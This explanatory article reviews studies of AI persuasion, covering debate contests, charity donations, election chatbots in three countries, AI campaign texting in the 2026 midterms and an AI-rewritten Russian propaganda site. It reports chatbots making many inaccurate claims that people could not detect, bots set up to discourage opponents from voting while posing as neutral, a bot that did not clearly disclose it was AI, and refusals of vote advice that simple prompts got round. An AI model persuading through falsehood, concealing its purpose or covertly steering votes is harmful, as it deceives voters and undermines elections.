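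Making more claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without thinking much about any of them.

The accuracy of the claims seems to have made little difference to persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with it, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

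Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. A rapid stream of claims blurs that distinction. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, people could inspect each reason in principle but hardly any of them in practice. How much false information they take in then depends mostly on the model and whoever deploys it. Some of the models in these experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

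### Getting people to give money

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can move a slider without giving anything up. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6 in text conversations with participants. After the conversation, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

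People who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. Claude's lead was therefore 14.7p (14.7 percentage points of the bonus), with a margin of error of about 3.4p. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to donate (6.0 percentage points more), but most of its lead came from larger donations. Among those who gave, the average donation was 12.9p higher with Claude than with a canvasser.

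This is probably the most impressive result in the study, because the canvassers were raising money for a cause their firm knew well. It also shows that AI's lead extends beyond opinions. But Claude had different instructions here, which were to explain what a donation would concretely achieve, an approach that had worked in earlier research on getting people to act. The experiment had no constrained version of Claude, so it's unclear whether speed and length explain the lead in donations as well.

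Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques that the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to helping them plan when to give. These ratings don't settle the question, because people who found Claude convincing may simply have rated it higher on everything. The stakes were also tiny, since giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly donation, let alone taking a political risk.

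### Ten months later

In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people re-rated the proposals they had discussed, five to ten months after the conversation and most often around ten.

| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

In the follow-up, about a seventh of AI's effect remained. The human effect was indistinguishable from zero, and AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (plausible range 0.5 to 2.4). The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up (published a plan for it in advance), but they analysed it with the same statistical models as before.

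In the *Science* study, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, nothing measurable would have been left after ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. A lasting shift of 2 points from one 14-minute chat is not trivial, and it would be hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers or careless clicking.

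Claude's effect on donations didn't last in the same way. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give to the charity. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The difference between them was 1.4p, with a plausible range from −2.2p to 5.0p.

A persuader seeking power can use almost the whole effect if they need a vote or a signature the same day, but they would have to persuade people repeatedly to keep them loyal for a year.

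### How superhuman is this?

In this setting, AI has achieved superhuman persuasion. It beat the experts in the same medium, in conversations of roughly the same length, with the same strangers, and on topics the humans had chosen. The AI wrote much more than the experts did, though, and when message length and speed were equal, the result was a tie. It still seems reasonable to count speed as part of the skill, since no real campaign would slow its chatbot down.

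AI argues faster and more fully in text than expert humans can. Its persuasive effect was about one and a half times that of champion debaters, apparently by much the same means. The results don't show that it understands people better than the debaters do, or that it has discovered a form of influence that humans lack. The measured effect falls far short of the charismatic leadership or control over behaviour that the strongest claims about AI persuasion describe.

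*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026) uses a much broader idea of persuasion, which includes building relationships, creating common knowledge and inventing ideologies. Linch's examples of peak human ability include Bill Clinton talking politics in person and Henry Kissinger conducting diplomacy. Such people relied for much of their success on their reputations, long acquaintance and what they could offer others, all of which these experiments excluded by design.

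Speech is another gap in the evidence. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes, so AI would lose much of its speed advantage if it had to talk. Human persuaders might also gain from rapport, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled listening added nothing. A spoken contest might well be closer, mostly because AI would do worse.

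The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. People trust a friend or a family doctor in a way they had no reason to trust the debaters or the AI, so outperforming a stranger is little evidence that the AI would outperform a friend. The stakes were low, and each participant heard only one side in a given conversation. In an election, somebody else would be making the opposite case, perhaps with the same model.

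The experiments also didn't test what happens when the same AI tries to persuade the same person repeatedly. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides some early evidence. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or an amateur human tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and the human persuaders earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When Claude pushed the wrong answer, they got 55% of the questions right, compared with 70% among people who took the quiz alone.

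But Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, while the humans' stayed level. Its lead shrank by about a point per question, from about 13 points at the start to around 4 by the tenth question. Claude's influence fell mainly on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. People who had confidently seen through one of these attempts followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, instead of 72.6%. They didn't penalise human persuaders in the same way.

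Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's lead came partly from its heavier use of words like "absolutely" and "definitely". That explanation doesn't fit the 2026 contest, where AI used fewer such words than the humans did. The effect of getting caught may apply more widely, though ten questions in one sitting are weak evidence about what happens over months of acquaintance. The effect also offers only limited protection, because people kept following Claude's correct advice at about the same rate throughout the quiz. A persuader that was usually honest, and lied only when it mattered, might therefore keep most of its influence for a long time.

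## Chatbot conversations and vote intentions in the United States, Canada and Poland

The human experts in those contests argued over policy proposals that many participants had probably never thought about. In a national election, voters know much more about the candidates and are often loyal to a party. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade people under these conditions. The study appeared in *Nature* in December 2025, on the same day as the *Science* experiments, and covers three national elections and one state referendum.

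### How the experiments worked

The US experiment took place before the November 2024 election, with 2,306 people from two online survey platforms. They rated their preference from 0 (strongly Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly Donald Trump), estimated their chances of voting, and said whom they would vote for that day. Half then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half chose a personal quality, such as integrity. All participants wrote a few lines about their choice, then discussed it with a chatbot randomly assigned to favour Harris or Trump. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes.

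The chatbot could search the web, and it knew the person's ratings and what they had written. It also had a second goal. If the person already supported its candidate, it encouraged them to vote. If they supported the opponent, it tried to get them to stay at home, for instance by arguing that one vote makes no difference or that abstaining is a form of protest. The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its real purpose only afterwards. (The press notice from Nature Asia (2025) describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, which doesn't match the study's own account.)

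Experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles followed in 2025, around those countries' national elections. All these conversations were about policy, and the chatbots no longer discouraged anyone from voting. The chatbots used models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and, in Canada, Meta, with no special training in persuasion.

### How far people moved

| Election | Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in stated vote |
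|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4 pp, Poilievre 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

These experiments had no control group, so each figure is the gap between people who talked to one side's chatbot and people who talked to the other's. In Canada, people who talked to the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, ended up 10 points closer to him than those who talked to the one for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader. Each chatbot had moved people by about 5 points from where they started. The *Science* study compared one persuader with a neutral conversation, so the fair comparison with its effects is roughly half the gap, or about 5 points in Canada and Poland and 1.5 in the United States.

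Stated vote intentions moved by similar amounts. Among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for her rose by a net 2.1 percentage points. Among those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot, the share who said they would vote for him rose by a net 1.4 points. In Canada, the net gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

The chatbots failed to discourage opponents from voting. Americans who talked to the other side's chatbot rated their chances of voting 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than before, a change indistinguishable from zero. Most participants had started at 100%, so their ratings had plenty of room to fall. Encouraging supporters to vote worked a little better, raising Americans' ratings by about 2.5 points. In Canada, encouragement had no clear effect, and in Poland it worked only for supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor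 of Warsaw.

### Why well-known candidates leave less room

The largest effects were in the referendum on a 2024 Massachusetts proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues recruited about 500 people and gave some of those with strong views a control conversation, in which the chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents of the proposal moved 14.8 points towards it compared with the control group, but this estimate is based on only 99 people and has a margin of error of about 9 points. Strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. Among people in the middle, the gap between those who talked to the "yes" chatbot and those who talked to the "no" chatbot was 22.7 points. The same conversations had no detectable effect on views about legalising cannabis, which most people had presumably made up their minds about long before.

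One explanation is that a person's opinion of a candidate is an average of everything they know about them. Suppose a voter knows 100 things about Trump, which score 20 out of 100 on average, and a chatbot adds five that score 80. The new average is (100 × 20 + 5 × 80) ÷ 105 = 22.9, a shift of 2.9 points. If the voter had known only 20 things with the same average, the chatbot's five would have raised it to 32, a shift of 12 points. By 2024 Americans had been hearing about Trump almost daily for nine years. Carney had become his party's leader only weeks before the Canadian election, and Karol Nawrocki, the conservative candidate in Poland, was a historian who had never held elected office.

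The ratings fit this explanation. In the United States, the statistical model, which relies mainly on people's starting preference, accounts for 94% of the variation in their final preference, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland.

The experiments also differed in ways other than familiarity. Half of the US conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, and in those the gap between the two chatbots was only about 2 points. It was about 3.8 points in the conversations about policy, which are the ones to compare with Canada and Poland. American voters may also be more attached to their parties, and the Massachusetts proposal was unfamiliar and not a clear party issue. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

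### Which arguments worked

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots not to use facts. The gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The instruction also ruled out reasoned argument, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts. Without either, the chatbots used metaphors, comparing Carney to a captain in rough seas and then to a skilled gardener.

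Personalisation mattered much less. A Polish version that gave everyone generic arguments had a gap of 8.4 points, not significantly different from the personalised version's 9.9. This agrees with the *Science* experiments, where facts helped and personal data added very little. A version with only a brief instruction, and no advice about tone or method, did about as well (8.1 points), so a campaign wouldn't need much skill at writing instructions to get most of the effect.

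The team also had AI models look for 27 persuasion techniques in the US conversations. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were less common and less persuasive. A referee of an earlier draft objected that these links between technique and success were only correlations, in a report *Nature* published in the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). The experiments in Canada and Poland, which the earlier draft didn't include, largely answer the objection for facts but not for the other techniques.

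### The difference in accuracy between the two sides

An AI fact-checker with access to the web scored the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one. The chatbots for right-wing candidates also scored lower in Canada and Poland, by only about 5 and 6 points. When the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies to the US participants, the pro-Trump replies were again less accurate. Vargiu and Nai interpret this as a sign that political persuasion exploits imbalances in what the models "know", even when the models are told to stick to facts.

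The size of the American gap is less certain than its direction. The fact-checker agreed well with professionals on a set of 207 news articles, and a panel of Democrats and Republicans on average accepted its verdict on each of the 80 statements they saw. But it also marked statements down for being one-sided, so an advocate who said only true things could lose many points. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's openness, mainly because it was subjective and biased. It gave 25 to a passage praising Trump's economic record, partly for leaving out that growth had begun under Barack Obama.

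Lower accuracy didn't clearly make the pro-Trump chatbot less persuasive. The gains in stated votes, 2.1 and 1.4 points, are close enough that the difference could be chance, and participants had no easy way to check what they were told.

### What remained after a month

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% replied. The researchers estimated that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. They used this equation:

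change after a month = a + b × (change straight after the chat) + c × (starting rating)

Here b is the share of a person's immediate change that is still present a month later, and a and c are constants estimated along with it. The estimate for b was 0.34. However, this method can find persistence where there is none. Suppose someone whose true position is 60 carelessly answers 57 at the start, then answers 60 after the chat and again a month later. Their answers show a lasting rise of 3 points even if the chat did nothing. Including the starting rating doesn't solve this, because that rating doesn't show which first answers were careless. The simulations used to test the method assumed that the first answers contained no such errors.

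A safer test is to compare the people who talked to one chatbot with those who talked to the other. A month later, the gap between the two groups was 26% of its original size and no longer distinguishable from zero. The gap in stated votes for Harris was 3.0 points, which was barely significant, and there was no gap for Trump. A third is still a plausible guess for how much of the effect lasted, since slightly more than that remained after a month in the much larger *Science* study. But the American experiment on its own is weak evidence that any effect lasted.

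### Compared with ordinary campaigning

Political scientists have long found that campaigns change few votes. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns mailed, telephoned or visited randomly selected voters. They concluded that such contact has, on average, almost no effect on whom people choose in general elections. Contact early in a campaign sometimes had an effect when researchers surveyed people soon afterwards, but the effect faded before election day. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported in 2020 on 59 experiments in which survey participants watched political advertisements. The effects were small regardless of the advertisement, its sponsor or the viewer.

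Drawing on this research, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and suggest that AI persuasion operates on a different scale. That seems fair for Canada and Poland, where one side's chatbot shifted stated vote by roughly 3 to 5 points (half of each gap in the table). In the United States the shift was between 1 and 2 points, which is larger than the effect of advertising but not dramatically so. David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told Scientific American that the findings count against the idea that changing political minds is extremely hard. Given the smaller US effect, though, changing minds about Trump and Harris still looks pretty hard.

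At least one direct comparison found no advantage for AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to watch a real campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, talk to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or do neither. Across three political issues, the video and the chatbot were almost equally persuasive. This is some evidence against the view that conversation is inherently more persuasive, especially since an eight-minute chat takes at least eight times as long as such a video. The result doesn't strictly contradict that of Lin and colleagues, whose study used different issues and chatbot instructions.

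Field experiments on campaigning include people who threw the leaflet away or didn't answer the door. Chatbot studies measure only people who took part in the conversation, so they are closer to the advertising surveys than to the field experiments. This difference may explain much of chatbots' apparent advantage over ordinary campaigning.

### Why a survey answer is not a vote

The participants were paid users of a platform where they expected to complete a task. A referee pointed out that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that distraction and cynicism could weaken the effect in a real campaign. In Canada, people who trusted AI more at the outset were also persuaded more. Those people might be the most likely to talk to a campaign's chatbot voluntarily. The effect on people who choose to talk to one could therefore be as large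 as in the experiment, but they would be a small and unrepresentative part of the electorate. They would also know that the chatbot came from a campaign, unlike participants who believed the AI was neutral.

The second difficulty is that stating a preference requires no commitment. Someone can go from 30 to 35 on a scale, or even name a different candidate, out of politeness or because an argument is fresh in their mind. They vote in private, after weeks of news, advertisements and conversations with family. The petition experiments show that a chatbot can get people to act, but those people could sign immediately.

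Lin and colleagues measured only what people said they would do, including whether they would vote. The typical participant in each country claimed to be 99% or 100% certain to vote, yet about a third of eligible Americans didn't vote in 2024. People who volunteer for surveys may be more politically active than average, but some participants were surely too confident. Public records in the United States show who voted but not whom they voted for, so even field experiments on vote choice usually rely on surveys taken near election day or on results from whole neighbourhoods.

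As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 Americans talk to a chatbot and the number who say they will vote for its candidate rises by 20, which is about what the pro-Harris chatbot achieved. If a third of that effect lasts until polling day, about 7 of the 20 will still support the candidate. If two-thirds of those people vote, the candidate gains 4 or 5 votes. The same 1,000 conversations held the day before the election might gain 13 votes, because almost none of the effect would have faded.

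Even so, Nawrocki won Poland's runoff in June 2025 by only 1.8 percentage points, so a net switch of 0.9% of voters would have produced a tie. In the experiment, stated runoff votes differed by 11 to 13 points between the two sides' chatbots, which implies that one side's chatbot shifted the vote by about 6 points. If none of that effect faded, everyone voted as they said they would, and Nawrocki's campaign did nothing similar, Trzaskowski's campaign would have needed chatbot conversations with about 15% of voters, or roughly 3 million, to tie.

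## AI text canvassing in the 2026 US midterms and the limit of attention

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, one American firm had AI agents send more than three million campaign texts, and by its own count just over 35,000 conversations followed. The midterms gave a first idea of how much it matters that voters on a campaign's phone list, unlike the paid participants in the experiments, have not agreed to talk.

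### What the agents did

The agents were language models that held text conversations with voters for campaigns. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes two suppliers. Convos.ai sells the software to local, state and federal campaigns. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trains agents for individual clients and sent the three million texts. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes a third supplier, Akillion. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a fourth, Daisychain, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*.

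A campaign gives the agent its website, speeches, press releases and any other material it wants the agent to use. Tom Carroll, the founder of Convos, says the agent discusses only that material. The agent texts each voter on a list, and the voter can ignore the message, opt out or reply. At Vector, a second AI system checks the agent's answers for mistakes. Convos' software also scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), so the campaign knows whom to contact again. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in West Virginia, got a score, a summary and a transcript for every conversation. He then phoned people the software had rated as strongly opposed to him.

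Vector trained its agents in deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about someone's experiences, listens at length and then connects the answers to the campaign's cause. This is a slightly odd choice given the *Science* experiments, where facts worked best and drawing people out did badly. An agent limited to a candidate's press releases may also run out of facts quickly. But people in those experiments had a reason to stay until the end, and good listening may matter more when they can stop replying at any moment.

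CBS News found that most states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, but not all of those laws require a disclaimer, and they cover faked pictures and recordings more than conversations. Parsi's campaign told people at the start that they were texting with a chatbot, but a demonstration bot from Convos introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which could easily describe a person, and called itself a digital assistant only when the reporter asked.

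Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI might not make it much less persuasive. One experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* compared a chatbot that said it was an AI with one that claimed to be human, and the two were equally persuasive. The experiment couldn't show whether disclosure makes people less likely to reply, because all participants were paid to take part.

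### From texts to votes

Vector's figures work out to about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. Parsi's campaign did slightly better, with about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7 per 100. Both figures come from people with an interest in the result. Vector also counted texts, not people. If it texted each person three times, it reached a million people, and about 3.5% of them replied.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. An hour of texting can consist of a few messages sent while cooking dinner, so it may not involve more attention than the nine-minute chats in the *Science* experiments.

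Campaigns could measure what the texts achieved by leaving a random part of the phone list alone and surveying both groups after the election. No firm or campaign seems to have published results from such a test in the weeks after the vote. Post-election coverage was mostly about AI-made advertisements. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) puts spending on these at $187 million or more, over 90% of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. The strategists and analysts it quotes thought the advertisements hadn't made much difference. They may be right, but the losing candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements, and we can learn little about text conversations from the effect of cartoonish videos.

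Without an evaluation, the best available estimate comes from a simple formula:

net votes moved = people contacted × share who converse × lasting effect

Suppose Vector's conversations had an average lasting effect of 5 percentage points. Then:

3,000,000 × 1.17% × 5% ≈ 1,750 votes

(It doesn't matter here that Vector counted texts instead of people, because the first two terms multiply to 35,000 conversations either way.)

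Five points is a generous assumption, because it's roughly the effect chatbots had in Canada and Poland before any of it had faded. If the immediate effect was 1.5 points, about the same as in the US experiment, and a third of it lasted until polling day, the three million texts moved about 175 votes. Vector had several clients, so even the larger total may have been spread over many races. With a lasting effect of 0.5 to 5 points, Parsi's 400 conversations gained him between 2 and 20 votes.

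These estimates could be too low. They leave out supporters who voted because an agent reminded them to, and the petition experiments suggest that chatbots are good at getting people to act on opinions they already hold. They also leave out any votes the campaign gained by using what it learned from the conversations. Santalucia describes one woman who told an agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone. A campaign that knows what worries people in a district can use that in every speech and leaflet. It's hard to estimate how many votes this adds, and campaigns could already learn a good deal from polls and ordinary canvassing.

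### The price of a vote

*Framework*, a May 2025 preprint by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, examined whether chatbots can win votes more cheaply than advertising. In the first experiment, which had 5,198 participants, some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the same policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The video and the conversations each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. In the second experiment, a chatbot only matched real campaign advertisements.

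The two methods differ in what it costs to reach somebody:

cost per vote = cost per person reached ÷ lasting effect

Chen, Kalla and colleagues used unskippable YouTube advertisements, which campaign professionals said cost about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. They paid to recruit people for the chatbots themselves, through advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, others offering $1 to do so, and the survey site Prolific, where they worked out the cost of hiring people.

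| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

On these figures, chatbots look more cost-effective than advertisements, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed effects. People in an experiment have to watch the video, but on YouTube they can look away or leave the room. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect measured in the survey would survive in a real YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for advertisements and assumed chatbots would keep 100% of their effect.

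With the median answer instead, an advertisement's lasting effect is 14% of 5 points, or 0.7 points, and the cost per vote is $0.05 ÷ 0.007, or about $7. To match that price, a chatbot that cost $2.39 per conversation would need a lasting effect of about 33 points, larger than any experiment has found even immediately after a conversation. Advertisements become cheaper than all three chatbot methods once they keep slightly more than 2% of their survey effect.

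There are good reasons to assume a low figure, however. Field experiments on campaigning have mostly found effects near zero, and experts tend to overestimate how well they can judge persuasion. The 5 points also came from a three-minute video that the researchers chose because it had worked well before, and a 30-second advertisement would probably do less. At $7 per vote, the $187 million spent on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms would have won about 27 million votes, around a quarter of the number who voted in 2022, and nearly all of those votes would have gone to Republicans. Nothing like that seems to have happened, so $7 can't be the average price. Perhaps the first few advertisements a voter sees win votes cheaply and the fiftieth does nothing.

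The assumption that chatbot conversations keep their full survey effect in real life is also too generous. A conversation should keep more of its effect than an advertisement does, because someone who types replies is paying attention, but participants who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those from Prolific. The $53 figure counts all 102 people who typed at least one message. Only 73 typed a second, and counting only those raises the cost to about $73. If conversations kept half of their survey effect in real life, all the chatbot costs would double, and most would be above $100. The study therefore doesn't show which method is cheaper.

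### Attention as the limit

It is much clearer that campaigns would struggle to get enough people to talk. The advertisement offering $1 appeared to 8,253 people, and 73 had what could reasonably count as a conversation. Only 1.2% typed anything, the same as Vector's rate with texts, even though Vector wasn't paying anyone. At the same rate of conversation, showing the advertisement to 130 million people, about half of all American adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that hired all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

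If the whole $170,000 of El-Sayed's contract with Daisychain went on AI texting, the texts would have had to win him 1,700 votes to match advertising's price of $100 per vote. If each conversation raised his support by 5 percentage points, that would have taken 34,000 conversations, almost as many as Vector had across all its clients.

Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the *Science* experiments, argues that exposure varies much more than persuasiveness, and so has more effect on how many people a message persuades. The evidence so far supports this. In the *Science* experiments, the strongest combination of methods was about 1.7 times as persuasive as the average conversation. Exposure ranges from almost everyone in a paid experiment to about one in 80 people sent a campaign text. The formula multiplies the two, so making Vector's agents 1.7 times as persuasive would raise its total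 from 1,750 votes to about 3,000, while getting 10% of people to reply would raise it to 15,000.

Skill and exposure aren't entirely separate, because a more skilled AI could write a first text that more people answer. But if so few people will reply for a dollar, better wording probably won't persuade many more.

### Voters who start the conversation themselves

Attention limits campaigns because they have to seek it out. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours one September evening going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He outlined his political beliefs, asked about the Senate candidates and moved on to the smaller races. No campaign had to pay to reach him or guess his phone number. If enough people do this, the rate at which they answer texts will no longer limit how many voters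 AI can reach.

So far, only a minority of Americans use chatbots for information about the elections. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from mid-October, 8% did, and 40% of those wanted suggestions on how to vote (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Figures from other surveys are much higher, up to 40% of adults, probably because their questions were broader. But even 8% of American adults is about 21 million people, or 600 times the number of conversations that Vector reported.

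In October 2026, researchers at Yale had about 2,500 people use ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to find out about the election, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The participants lived in 35 states with Senate races and used chatbots at least weekly. Most wanted basic information, such as who was running, but 36% asked for help in choosing a candidate. When people asked for a recommendation without sharing their views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After people shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The study didn't measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, or whether people followed them.

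The 79% figure is hard to reconcile with an audit by Princeton researchers, who had 160 people put a fixed list of questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts in the four days leading up to the vote. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results most likely differ because the Princeton questions were one-off requests, while the Yale participants could explain their views and keep asking. Reporters saw a similar pattern when they tried five chatbots for NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. All five refused at first, but four produced a list of candidates within two or three prompts, in most cases after the reporters said they were in a hurry.

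A recommendation that matches someone's stated views may not change their vote. But people seem to use chatbots particularly for local races with little news coverage, where they know almost nothing about the candidates. The experiments in Massachusetts and Canada suggest that a few new facts move people most when they know so little.

### The companies behind the chatbots

A campaign that texts a voter pays for the conversation and decides what its agent will argue. OpenAI has already made most of the decisions about what ChatGPT will say to a voter who opens it, by choosing how to train the model, which questions it should refuse and which sources it uses. The conversation also costs OpenAI very little. This puts it in a position somewhat like that of a company that controls what a social media feed shows.

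ChatGPT's choice of sources shows how quickly a company can change what voters read. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would present voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with election officials. In the Princeton audit, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works before the vote. None did when the researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). The share of answers in which ChatGPT named the candidate who best matched someone's priority also rose, from 0.3% to 5.5%. These changes came after the vote and were probably harmless, but they reached users without their having to do anything.

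Such changes aren't always deliberate. Infobae's *La IA está cambiando las elecciones y la política* (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked a dozen models about 12,000 questions almost daily, starting in July 2024. The models' answers to the same questions changed over time, sometimes abruptly, and only some of the changes coincided with updates the companies had announced.

Chatbots from different companies can also favour different parties. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. Parikh used the developer versions of the models and told them not to hedge. The ordinary apps declined to answer the same question,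 although he says simple prompts got round the refusals and gave largely the same results. Grok cited X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls, in 41% of its answers, while ChatGPT often used outlets that have partnerships with OpenAI.

In the worst case, one company would run every chatbot that those 21 million people consulted and secretly have them argue for one party. If all of those people voted, the party would gain about a million votes with a lasting effect of 5 points, or about 100,000 with an effect of 0.5 points. Vector's equivalent figures were 1,750 and 175. The difference comes entirely from the number of people reached, since the assumed persuasiveness is the same.

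Nothing suggests that any company did this in 2026. The Princeton researchers found that when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of the user, it leaned towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. That might make people more confident in what they already think, but it wouldn't systematically help either side. If 160 volunteers were enough to detect a slant that small, a company would have trouble hiding a chatbot that openly pushed one party. It would be harder to prove that a chatbot favoured a party through its choice of which facts to mention first. Detection could also come too late, since the researchers published their results six days after the vote.

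The companies don't fully control the answers either, because chatbots with web search repeat what they find. Campaigns have started to write their websites with this in mind. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a test on Georgia's Senate race in which chatbots cited the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, more readily than his Republican opponent, Mike Collins, because Ossoff's issue pages were easier to read and better annotated. A campaign that can't get more than one voter in 80 to answer a text may do better by writing for the chatbots voters already use.

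## Covert influence campaigns and the limits of distrust, competition and saturation

The firms that texted voters in 2026 didn't always admit to using AI, but they generally named the candidate they worked for. Covert influence campaigns hide who is behind them, usually by inventing news sites, experts or ordinary citizens. Language models have made this much cheaper. The campaigns documented so far produced a lot of text but mostly got little engagement, and hardly anyone has measured whether they changed people's minds.

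### A Russian news site before and after AI

The best-studied case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators belonged to a Russian influence network and published under the names of journalists who didn't exist. Until September 2023, they copied articles almost word for word from other outlets, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a particular slant. Some of these went online with the model's notes still attached, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light. The notes helped Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, date the change and compare the site before and after it.

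After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as it had in its busier months beforehand. Something else may have changed at the same time, such as the number of staff. Wack and colleagues also found a wider range of topics, which they measured by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

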